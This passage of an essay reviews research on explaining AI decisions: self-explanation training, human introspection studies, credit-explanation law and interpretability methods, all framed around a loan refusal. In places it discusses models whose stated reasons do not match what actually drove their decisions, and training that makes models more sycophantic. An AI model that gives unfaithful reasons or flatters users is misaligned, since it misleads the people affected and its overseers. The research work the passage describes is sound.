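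The explanations also changed when the researchers deliberately changed the model's behavior. While training the model to explain its answers to exam questions, they taught it to answer nonsense questions in the same format. They gave it no explanations for the nonsense questions, but it correctly described the effect of the cue on 90.5 percent of them. In other tests they added ordinary conversations or warm, empathetic dialogue to the training, which can make a model more inclined to agree with users, and the explanations changed along with the behavior. A bank could use this to detect side effects of training. But in all these tests the researchers trained the explanations and the behavior at the same time, so the results don't show that explanations would stay accurate if a bank retrained its model months later.

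### Training for agreement

*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from an overlapping group of researchers, proposes making agreement between a model's descriptions and its behavior a general aim of training. It argues that the usual methods judge each output separately. A refusal letter and the refusal itself can each look fine alone. An inconsistency shows up only when someone compares the letter with what the model does when the applicant's details change.

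Their proposal adds a score φ to the usual training objective:

usual objective + λ × average φ

In the simplest version, φ is 0 if a group of outputs is consistent and −1 if it is not. Suppose the model outputs the explanation that it would have approved our applicant if she had no late payments. The training program removes the late payments from the application and runs the model again. If the model still rejects the application, φ is −1.

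Pres and colleagues classify self-descriptions by what they describe and by whether they compare two cases or state a general property. The examples below adapt their scheme to lending.

| Subject | Comparison of two cases | General property |
|---|---|---|
| Internal mechanisms | "Replacing this activation would turn my refusal into an approval." | "This feature is active when a file contains late payments." |
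| Behavior | "I would approve this applicant if her credit history were longer." | "I tend to refuse people with short histories." |
| Uncertainty | "I am more confident about this applicant than about the last one." | "About 70 percent of my default predictions are correct." |
| Weights | "Training on last year's files made me stricter than training on this year's would have." | "Training on these files made me stricter about late payments." |

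A refused applicant mostly needs the two statements about behavior. The first row is for engineers, although its second entry also uses a concept from lending. Most of these claims can be checked by running the model again, but checking a claim about accuracy also requires knowing which borrowers defaulted.

Training can make a model's description of itself match its behavior by changing either one, and Li wants it to change both. If a model learns to state that it ignores a user's suggestions, she would like its diagnoses to stop depending on them. For a lender, this could be better than a model correctly reporting that it uses postcodes, since a model that states that it ignores postcodes would then have to ignore them.

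A model's explanations can agree with its decisions without the model being useful. A model that refused everyone and always explained that nothing would have changed its decision would be perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues recognize this kind of failure, so they combine consistency with the usual objective, which rewards useful answers. They also warn that demanding consistency might make a model worse at tasks that need flexibility, and they cite work in which consistency training made a model more likely to agree with users.

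### What this view claims against the others

If the approach succeeds, an auditor could learn a network's reasons without having to read the network. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's bank could keep its neural network and question it, much as an employer questions a loan officer. Li also expects the training to make networks more readable, because it would push a model that must behave as it describes itself to rely on things it can describe. Her post reports no experiment that tests this.

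The idea that architecture matters faces a more direct challenge. Qwen had no component designed for monitoring itself, yet it learned from examples to predict how a hint would affect its answers. Pres and colleagues note that researchers used to build useful structure into networks, but that general architectures trained on more data often made this unnecessary. They propose imposing structure on the outputs instead. Sloman could reply that training may have organized the network into the parts he described. The shared processing in Guo's experiments and the workspace that others have reported in a language model might suggest this. If so, architecture would still matter, but engineers would no longer have to design it.

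Li argues against separate explanatory layers because an outside explainer has only the information people pass to it and must learn to interpret that information. Users would also have to deal with two systems that might contradict each other. She would still use outside methods to supply the correct answers for training and to check the results, so the model can learn those methods' faults. For example, if a bank trained its model on reasons derived from Shapley values, the model would also learn the bank's choice of reference applicant.

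### Learning only what explanations sound like

The most serious objection is that training rewards a model for producing the right words, which it may learn to do without using any information about its own internal workings. Li gives the example of "Paris is the capital of", where anyone can tell that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the". Labeling the important words correctly in a thousand such sentences shows only that the model understands English. Likewise, a loan model trained on explanations that usually cite late payments could learn to cite them whenever they appear on the form.

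The best experiments described here were designed with this in mind. A model cannot guess Plunkett's random weights from common sense, and Guo's model contradicted its training labels when its behavior had changed. These results are difficult to explain as imitation of human reasons. However, they do not establish introspection, since a model might learn how it tends to behave without access to the particular decision. Other researchers have designed tests to separate these possibilities in language models without special training in self-report.

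It is also unclear how far the skill extends. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single task. They add that the method needs some examples where the cue matters and some where it does not. If a bank's model refuses nearly everyone with or without the cue, it will learn to answer "would not change" every time. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and raised a faithfulness score from near zero to as much as 0.664. The improvement carried over to new tasks but much less to new kinds of influence. Llama, trained on the effect of randomly inserted adverbs, became slightly better at disclosing the effect of a user's stated opinion. Training on stated opinions did not help with adverbs, and Qwen showed no such transfer.

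Writing a refusal letter is harder than the task in most of these experiments. Plunkett's models had five named attributes to weigh, and Guo's had to judge a cue that the researchers had already picked out. For a letter, the model has to answer an open question, and if it relied on the postcode, it would have to mention it unprompted. Li and colleagues advise always checking a model's self-reports against more rigorous methods in high-stakes settings. A bank could do this by changing the stated factor and running the application again, as Debrief did with its simulated pilot.

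## Does a stated reason have to be the real cause?

A refusal letter can justify a decision by showing that the lender had good grounds for it, or it can report what caused the decision. "Late payments and a short credit history" would justify our applicant's refusal whichever program scored her, since lenders have good reason to avoid people with both. But it correctly reports the cause only if the credit-record scorer scored her.

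Engineers can attach an explainer like Wick's to any system if the letter only has to justify the decision. If the letter has to report the cause, the explainer needs information about what the system used. People are the usual standard of comparison, so it matters whether they give a justification or the cause when asked for their reasons.

### What people get wrong about their reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a study disguised as a consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

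In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". The pair "ocean-moon" was meant to bring Tide to mind. On average, such pairs doubled how often students gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 percent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

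People also reported being influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description believed that it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted almost the same pattern of effects, so reading it in context had not made the first group's reports any more accurate. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often answer such questions from general ideas about what influences people, much as an outside observer would. A letter-writing program that guesses from the application form does something similar.

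Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux found a more extreme case in a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. After this operation, each half sees only one side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and usually only the left half can speak. The researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to point to related pictures. One hand chose a chicken and the other a shovel. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half gave this explanation without having seen the snowy scene, which matched the shovel. His answer was fluent and apparently sincere, so fluency and apparent sincerity don't show that a speaker knows the real cause of a choice.

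In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to swap the photographs, then showed participants the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants pointed out the swap in only 13 percent of these trials, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). In most of the rest they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. If someone cites a feature that only the rejected photograph has, that feature cannot have caused the choice.

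### What people get right

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. However, their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also allowed that a shopper who cited another reason might have named a more important cause than position, and that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. The following year, critics objected that several of the studies behind the theory used unsuitable statistical tests.

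*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a different objection, that the stocking study tested the wrong thing. It argues that introspection should be judged only on the decision process, and that the position of the stockings was a cause of that process rather than part of it. A shopper could then correctly report that the last pair had seemed the finest without knowing why. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it would not help a refused loan applicant. A loan officer could truthfully report that she doubted the applicant would repay without knowing that the address had caused her doubt.

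The choice-blindness result has held up in part. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people in Singapore reported 16.9 percent of swaps at once, close to the original figure. But by the time the researchers had asked a general question about problems with the experiment, 75 percent of the participants had mentioned a swap. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, which counted both immediate and later reports, 60 people detected 34 percent of swaps between neutral faces and 18 percent of swaps between sad ones.

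Grassi and colleagues suspected that many people notice a swap and keep quiet. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, and swapped the chosen picture eight times for each person. Participants looked at the picture for five seconds before explaining their choice. They reported 56 percent of the swaps at once. After the researchers revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs, participants identified 84 percent of the swapped ones and rarely picked pairs that had not been swapped. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not reported, a sign of surprise. Ten participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Nine of them had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for choosing a picture they had not chosen.

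These participants had more swaps to notice than those in the original study, and no conjuring trick to convince them that they had chosen the picture in front of them, so the results don't show that Johansson and Hall's participants also noticed the swaps. But they do weaken choice blindness as evidence that people lack access to their choices. They are less reassuring about stated reasons, since some people will defend a choice they know they didn't make.

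The best evidence that people can know their reasons comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two movies, each described by nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the traffic nearby. They then rated how much each attribute had counted. The researchers compared these ratings with weights estimated from the choices, much as Plunkett and colleagues did with language models. Unlike earlier researchers, they accounted for the possibility that participants took shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute.

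The average correlation between a person's stated and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Participants were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly reported the whole combination of shortcuts they had used, still two to three times the rate expected by chance.

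People could have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The people who had made the choices were still more accurate, with correlations higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. They seem to have had information that the observers lacked, and Morris and colleagues think it probably came from introspection.

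These findings are consistent with the stocking study. In Morris's experiments, every factor meant to matter was on a list, and the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson studied influences that nobody would think to list. A loan officer may therefore know well how heavily she weighed late payments and still overlook the effect of an applicant's clothes or address, which are the influences a refused applicant would most want to know about.

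### Should machines owe more than people do?

Some philosophers and lawyers conclude from human errors of this kind that people ask too much of machines. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) makes this case most strongly. It cites a British parliamentary committee that wanted no AI system to make decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation", and accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks. Yet judges and loan officers rely on hunches they cannot trace, and nobody asks them to explain how their brains work. One researcher quoted in the paper thinks that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one.

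Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation and ask what kind of explanation it should require. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to explain behavior. We can explain it by physics, by the design of the parts, or by beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. If Mary stays home on a Saturday night, a good explanation is that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. Describing her neurons would only obscure this. They argue that a machine's decisions should be explained at the same level, for example by giving the factors that influenced a decision or the changes that would have reversed it.

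Some evidence suggests that people overrate how well they understand one another's decisions. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, reports experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. Participants considered a decision, such as whether a defendant would reoffend or which job candidate to hire, and claimed to understand a human expert's process better than an algorithm's. When other participants first had to explain how the decision would be made, their ratings of their own understanding fell for both, but further for the human. In some cases the gap between the two disappeared.

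Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reasoning of Zerilli and colleagues in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. Therefore, that concern is mistaken.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with two arguments. The first targets premise 2, in Hill's terms. They describe the crash of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A program that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, which malfunctioned. An explanation in terms of beliefs and goals would be that the program "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That explanation leaves out what investigators most needed to know, that a single faulty sensor could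 have such an effect. Their second argument is that engineers can inspect and change a program's design far more easily than a brain, which makes people more responsible for what programs decide. This gives people a reason to demand more, even if a program's stated reasons are as good as a person's.

The example shows that someone should be able to get an explanation of the design, but that person doesn't have to be the passenger or the loan applicant. If a faulty database put the applicant in the wrong postcode, a letter citing her address would give her the true reason and let her correct the error. The bank would still need an engineer to find out why the database was wrong.

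Their second argument challenges premise 1. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures and takes 1,200 pixel values as its input. One of its learned features might be

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the color value of one pixel. No belief that a person could put into words corresponds to this feature. Dennett held that the intentional stance applies only if it helps to predict behavior. If nobody can tell what the network "believes", it has no reasons of the kind that people give. An approximate translation into words would not solve the problem, because nobody could check whether it was faithful.

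This argument is weaker when the inputs have names. Even if nobody can interpret a loan network's internal features, its operators can change an applicant's payment record and see whether the decision changes. A short list of such changes would be the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues want. The argument is much harder to answer for networks that decide from images or raw text.

Hill accepts premise 1 but rejects premise 2. He argues that human opacity is tolerable because human minds are similar to one another, change slowly, and have been familiar to us for a long time. AI systems are more varied, change fast, and may reach decisions in ways no person would. His examples include a machine that converts the universe into paper clips and a program that discriminates in lending. A prejudiced loan officer is likely to discriminate in familiar ways, but a program might find new ones,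 and plausible explanations would help to hide them.

Hill offers this as a reason to distrust opaque systems in general, but gives little evidence about how often they discriminate in new ways. Even if he is right, a regulator could look for discrimination without better explanations, by testing decisions for unequal results. But his argument does identify a danger in accepting human standards. When a program gives a reason that sounds like a loan officer's, readers may assume the program reached its decision as she would.

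Another difference is that people who state a reason commit themselves to it. If an officer refuses one applicant because of a short credit history and approves the next despite an equally short one, her colleagues can accuse her of inconsistency. Some philosophers think this pressure helps to make stated reasons true over time, because people adjust their later decisions to fit them. This fits follow-up studies of choice blindness, in which participants who saw the same pair of faces again tended to choose the one they had mistakenly defended. A letter-writing program has no such effect on a separate scorer, so the postcode scorer would not start to consider payment records however many letters mentioned them. Training a model to behave as it describes itself, as Li and her colleagues propose, is an attempt to create this link.

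The two sides of the argument about double standards are closer than they seem. In a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of reasons will often be enough if it can track the system's behavior. An explanation that cites late payments tracks the credit-record scorer's behavior, because its decision changes when the payments change. The same explanation does not track the postcode scorer's behavior once someone varies the applicant's details. So even an opponent of the double standard has grounds to reject the false letter, though he would not require the explanation to include the arithmetic or the design of the network.

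### What the law asks of lenders

American law requires a lender to state the factor it actually used. DeCamp's *Better Practices for Explainable Decisions* gives the example of an Apple credit card customer who complained in 2019 that his wife's limit was one-twentieth of his, although they owned all their assets jointly. A company representative explained, "It was the algorithm." That answer would not satisfy Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation also rules out vague references to a lender's internal standards.

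The official commentary on Regulation B comes close to distinguishing a decision's cause from its justification. The stated reasons must describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with repaying a loan. A lender using the postcode scorer would therefore have to cite the applicant's address, however odd that sounded, but would not have to justify using it. Citing the address would not make its use lawful, since the same Act prohibits discrimination.

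The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In May 2022 it stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It warned that lenders who use post-hoc methods to approximate a model must be able to check the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. In September 2023 it confirmed that the rule against ticking the nearest reason on the sample forms also applies to lenders that use complex algorithms. For example, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of what she bought would probably have to describe the behavior in more detail than "purchasing history". The circulars interpret the Act and Regulation B, so the underlying duty would remain even if the bureau withdrew the circulars.

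European data-protection law starts instead from what people may learn about the use of their data. The General Data Protection Regulation gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Walmsley also quotes a passage about a right to obtain an explanation of a decision and to challenge it, but Zerilli and colleagues point out that this passage is in a recital, an introductory statement that is not itself binding. So for years it was unclear how much a company had to explain.

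The EU's Court of Justice gave an answer in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

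The phrase "actually applied" rules out a justification written afterwards without regard to the process. But the court did not ask for the program's inner workings, and its suggestion about different data is close to a counterfactual explanation. An outside layer could supply such an explanation by changing the inputs and rerunning the credit check. Wick's explainer could not be relied on to supply one, because it looks for a plausible chain of reasoning without running such tests.

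Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a right to ask the organization that makes a decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person asking. Under the Act's original timetable, this right applies from 2 August 2026. Because the explanation must cover the system's role, a bank whose staff made the final decision would have to explain how they had used the system's credit score. An officer who had simply accepted the score could not present the refusal as her own assessment of the applicant's record.

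### What the reason is for

The harm a false reason does depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Suppose the bank uses the postcode scorer and sends the applicant the usual letter about late payments and a short history.

She may want to contest the decision. If she discovers that the late payments were a clerical error, she will ask the bank to correct its files and score her again, but the postcode scorer will produce the same refusal. She has no reason to object that people should not lose a loan because of where they live, though that objection might have succeeded.

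The letter is no better as advice, because following it would not raise her score. Even a true account of the cause may not be useful advice if it leaves out what would change the decision, as the Shapley values did.

An auditor looking for bias would be worse off with these letters than with none. Everyone the postcode scorer refused has both marks, so if she checked every letter against the files, she would find no mistakes and might conclude that the bank judges people on their records. If the letters gave the real cause, she would know to look at addresses.

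Prediction is the only purpose the false reason serves fairly well, at least for a while. A broker who assumed that the bank refuses people with both marks would be right about every applicant in the files. But he would be wrong about an applicant with a perfect record who had moved into the postcode, or one with both marks who lived elsewhere, and he would have no warning.

A reason that did not cause the decision can still help settle whether the applicant should have received the loan. A manager who reviews the file might decide that late payments and a short history are enough for a refusal under the bank's policy, whatever the scorer used. This would be a new decision based on the applicant's record, so a second letter citing those two reasons would be true.

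## Do trained networks contain domain concepts, and does their design affect it?

The explanation "The network refused her because of late payments" can accurately describe how a network works only if something inside the network represents late payments. Suppose the bank replaces its credit-record scorer, which takes late payments as an input, with a neural network that takes only raw records, such as transactions and account opening dates. The network gives every applicant the same score as the old scorer did, and an engineer suspects that a few of the network's hidden units represent "repayment record".

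A diagnostic classifier could show that those units contain the information. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers used such classifiers between 2016 and 2019 to build a rich catalogue of what networks' activations contain. But a classifier cannot show that a network uses the information, so the engineer needs an experiment to test that.

### Swapping a hidden state

She writes down a simple high-level model that computes the score from repayment record and length of credit history, with the same deductions as before. She then checks whether changing the suspected units affects the network's output in the same way that changing "repayment record" affects the model's. If it always does, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory.

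The engineer takes realistic new values for the units from a second applicant, a method called an interchange intervention. She runs the network on this applicant, who has always paid on time and has a long credit history, and records the values of the suspected units. Then she runs it on our applicant, overwrites those units with the recorded values and lets the rest of the calculation finish. She can also copy values from our applicant to the second.

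| Units copied from | Units copied into | Score before | Predicted score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second applicant | Our applicant | 50 | 90 |
| Our applicant | Second applicant | 100 | 80 |

The prediction in the first row is 90 because our applicant should now count as someone with a clean record and a short history. If the network returned 100, the units would also have carried over the long history. If it still returned 50, the units would have had no effect on the score, whatever information they contained.

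Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the prediction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the high-level model abstracts the network exactly at 100 percent accuracy and only approximately at lower values. The figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Our example has four kinds of applicant, so there are 16 ways to choose one to supply the units and one to receive them. Units that did nothing would still match the predicted decision in 12 of the 16 cases, because most swaps should not change the decision. They would match the predicted score in only eight, so the engineer should compare scores.

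The concept may also not have any units to itself. With L and S standing for late payments and a short history, as before, a network could store them in two units as

u = L + S and v = L − S

For our applicant, u is 2 and v is 0, and for the second applicant both are 0. Copying only u from the second applicant to ours would transfer a mixture of the two concepts. But L equals (u + v)/2 and S equals (u − v)/2, so the engineer can calculate L and S, replace our applicant's L with the second applicant's, and convert back to u and v. Our applicant then has u = 1 and v = −1, and the network treats her as someone with a clean record and a short history.

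Researchers usually don't know the right axes in advance. Distributed alignment search finds them by gradient descent, adjusting the axes until the swaps give the predicted outputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes its use on a network that saw two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the pairs were alike, with the objects matching in both pairs or differing in both. Psychologists had proposed that anyone who solves this task first judges each pair and then compares the two judgments. No set of individual units matched the judgments of each pair, but rotating the axes showed that the network did work this way. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the same kind of test to Alpaca, a language model.

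Geiger and his co-authors also adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. Suppose a bank error makes a punctual payment look late, the network's repayment state changes to "late", and the score falls. The engineer can then explain the bad decision as a mistake about the applicant's repayment record. She could not do this if the state always matched the network's output.

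### When passing the test proves too little

Distributed alignment search looks for axes that make the swaps succeed, so a flexible enough search might succeed with any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is so. If researchers may use any reversible map between hidden states and variables, however contorted, they can match any algorithm to any network that meets five conditions:

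- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
- Every output is reachable from every layer.
- The network has enough units, suitably arranged, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network already gives the right answers.

Most real networks come close to meeting the first four. The proof works because a hidden state that differs for every application also identifies the application, so the map can act like an enormous lookup table. For any two applicants in a swap, it can supply a hidden state that leads to the predicted output.

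This would be a problem for an auditor of the postcode scorer, which gives the right answers for everyone in the bank's files. If a neural version of the scorer also preserved repayment records in its hidden units, an unrestricted map could make it appear to decide by those records.

The experiments went further than the proof by including networks that could not do the task. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences in which two people are introduced and one then gives something to the other. The correct answer is the recipient's name. The models came from the Pythia family and had 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only those with 160 million or more learned the task, yet the flexible maps found the proposed algorithm in every model. They also found it, with 100 percent accuracy, in models whose weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task after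 about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers gave near-perfect results from the start of training.

Maps restricted to rotations gave more sensible results. They came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task. This suggests that training makes the relevant information simpler to find, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot justify that intuition formally. Researchers who use only rotations may miss concepts that a network stores in a more complicated way, but if they allow more complicated maps, there is no agreed limit on how complicated those maps can be.

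Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who pointed out that under loose definitions of computation, almost any physical object counts as running almost any program. They accept that a network implements whatever algorithm the map matches to it, but deny that every such match explains the network, because a good explanation should predict what the network will do in new cases. An engineer could find her axes using one set of borrowers and test them on others, or find them using car loans and test them on mortgages. The language-model maps did poorly on a test of this kind, with low accuracy when the researchers used one set of names to find the map and different names to test it.

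Restricting the map is still not a complete safeguard. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that even straight-line maps can create a concept by joining two unrelated parts of a network. Consider two hidden values, p and q. The first is 1 for people who have paid late and 0 for everyone else, but nothing in the network uses it. The second is normally 0 for everyone, and raising it by 1 would take 20 points off the score. An engineer who swaps p while keeping q − p fixed will see this:

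p from 0 to 1, so q from 0 to 1, so the score falls by 20

For applicants with long histories, late payments should have exactly this effect. The engineer would conclude that the network uses p to represent late payments, even if it calculates the deduction in a completely different way.

The researchers produced such a "parasite feature" in the language model Pythia-1b using the deliberately absurd rule that sentences about a man take a singular verb and sentences about a woman take a plural one. No competent model follows this rule, yet they found axes along which swapping the subject's gender shifted the model toward a singular or plural verb.

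Their other example is more worrying because the concept was plausible. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 percent accuracy, and one hypothesis is that it uses a "carry the one" variable. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, but adding 18 and 11 does not. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the variable's value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a state that behaved this way. But deleting it reduced accuracy only to 98.8 percent, while deleting random parts of the same size left accuracy at 99.1 percent. The model was apparently adding without that state, though the researchers call this strong evidence rather than proof because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

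So before an engineer puts a concept in a letter, she should check that the swaps also work on borrowers whose records weren't used to find the state, and that deleting the state makes the network's ordinary decisions worse.

### Familiar concepts and new ones

In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues at Google introduced a method called TCAV for testing whether a concept that people choose matters to a network. To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognizes zebras, they collected pictures of stripes and random pictures, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the network's activations. The classifier gives a direction, v, that leads from "not striped" to "striped". For each picture of a zebra, they then calculated whether a small step along v would raise the network's output for "zebra". The TCAV score is

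number of zebra pictures for which the output would rise ÷ number of zebra pictures

A score well above those for random directions suggests that the network is sensitive to stripes. Kim's team also applied the method to a network that graded diabetic eye disease. The scores mostly agreed with the signs that doctors use, but for a mild grade the network was also sensitive to a sign that doctors associate with a more serious grade. A doctor could immediately understand and criticize this because it was expressed in terms doctors already use.

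TCAV doesn't search for axes that make an intervention succeed, so it is less prone to overfitting than distributed alignment search. But Sutter and colleagues suggest that a direction found by a linear classifier might also happen to steer an unrelated output, in which case a high TCAV score could be a coincidence.

The chess program AlphaZero is a good test of whether networks form a field's concepts without help, because it learned entirely by playing against itself. Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, published a study of it in 2022. They trained linear classifiers and similar models to predict human chess concepts, such as material balance or king safety, from the network's activations at different layers and stages of training. Many of these concepts became much easier to predict as the network learned. Kramnik also compared how successive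 versions played, and thought that between 16,000 and 32,000 training steps the program mainly got better at valuing the pieces, and that it got better at assessing king safety later.

AlphaZero's overlap with human chess concepts is striking because nobody had labeled a position "unsafe king" for it. The classifiers show mainly that the concepts were present, and the study doesn't establish how much AlphaZero's play depends on them. Chess concepts may also be unusually easy to rediscover, since the same fixed rules make them useful to any strong player.

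Lisa Schut and colleagues looked instead for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They searched its activations for directions that explained its choice of plan and kept those that passed two checks. A weaker version of AlphaZero had to improve after training on examples of the concept, which showed that the concept was teachable. The concept also had to fit AlphaZero's own games better than games between people, which suggested that it was new.

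The researchers then gave four top grandmasters chess puzzles based on the surviving concepts. The players tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. The sample was small, and some of the gain may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Still, the result suggests that experts can learn some machine concepts that are new to them.

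A lending network might likewise have learned a real pattern that no loan officer has noticed. The grandmasters learned from examples, not from a definition, so a letter that gave "pattern 17" as the reason for refusal would be useless until somebody had studied, named and explained the pattern.

### Different architectures, different training

If networks of different designs form the same internal features, the choice of design matters less for explanation. In 2024, Junxuan Wang and colleagues compared two small language models to test whether they do. One was a transformer, the usual design, which can access every earlier word in a text. It had about 160 million parameters. The other was Mamba, a state-space model with about 130 million parameters, which compresses the earlier text into a running summary of fixed size.

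The researchers used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features, with only a few of the many available features active at a time. They ran both models on the same text and looked for pairs of features that were active on the same words. Most features in one model had a similar counterpart in the other. The models also had similar mechanisms for continuing a repeated sequence. For example, if "credit history" has appeared earlier and "credit" appears again, the mechanism makes "history" more likely. Mamba's version differed mainly in moving information along by one position.

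This is evidence against one of these designs being much easier to explain than the other. However, both models learned from the same text, so the shared features may come from the data. The sparse autoencoders also represent both models in the same format, which could make the models look more alike than they are. Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

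The training procedure may matter more. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, with Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, compared networks that produce the same picture but learned to do so in different ways. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its color. One group came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the program produced mutated versions of the networks that generated them. Researchers call this search open-ended because nobody set a target in advance. Kumar's team trained the other group, which had the same structure, by gradient descent to reproduce the finished pictures.

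The networks drew nearly identical pictures but differed internally. In a Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing one weight opened or closed the mouth, while changing another affected an eye. Changing weights in the trained version mostly distorted several parts of the skull at once. Kumar and his co-authors call the trained network's representation "fractured", because it handles one regularity in several separate places, and "entangled", because it mixes things that should be independent. They suspect that large networks have the same fault, and that it limits how well those networks generalize and learn new things.

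If Kumar and his co-authors are right, two lenders' networks could agree on every applicant while only one contained anything like the concept of a repayment record. They present their claim about large networks as a hypothesis, and their comparison, which covers tiny networks and a handful of pictures, is too narrow to establish it for ordinary networks. Representing a mouth as a unit doesn't help a network reproduce a single picture, but it would help one trained on millions of different faces. The Picbreeder networks also started simple and grew while people repeatedly chose among their variations, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from gradient descent itself.

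### Networks with few connections

The best evidence that low-level design affects readability comes from networks with most of their connections removed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many others, so training favors networks that keep concepts separate. FICO limits the inputs to each hidden unit of its credit models for a similar reason.

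The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. They called what remained a circuit and counted its connections. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

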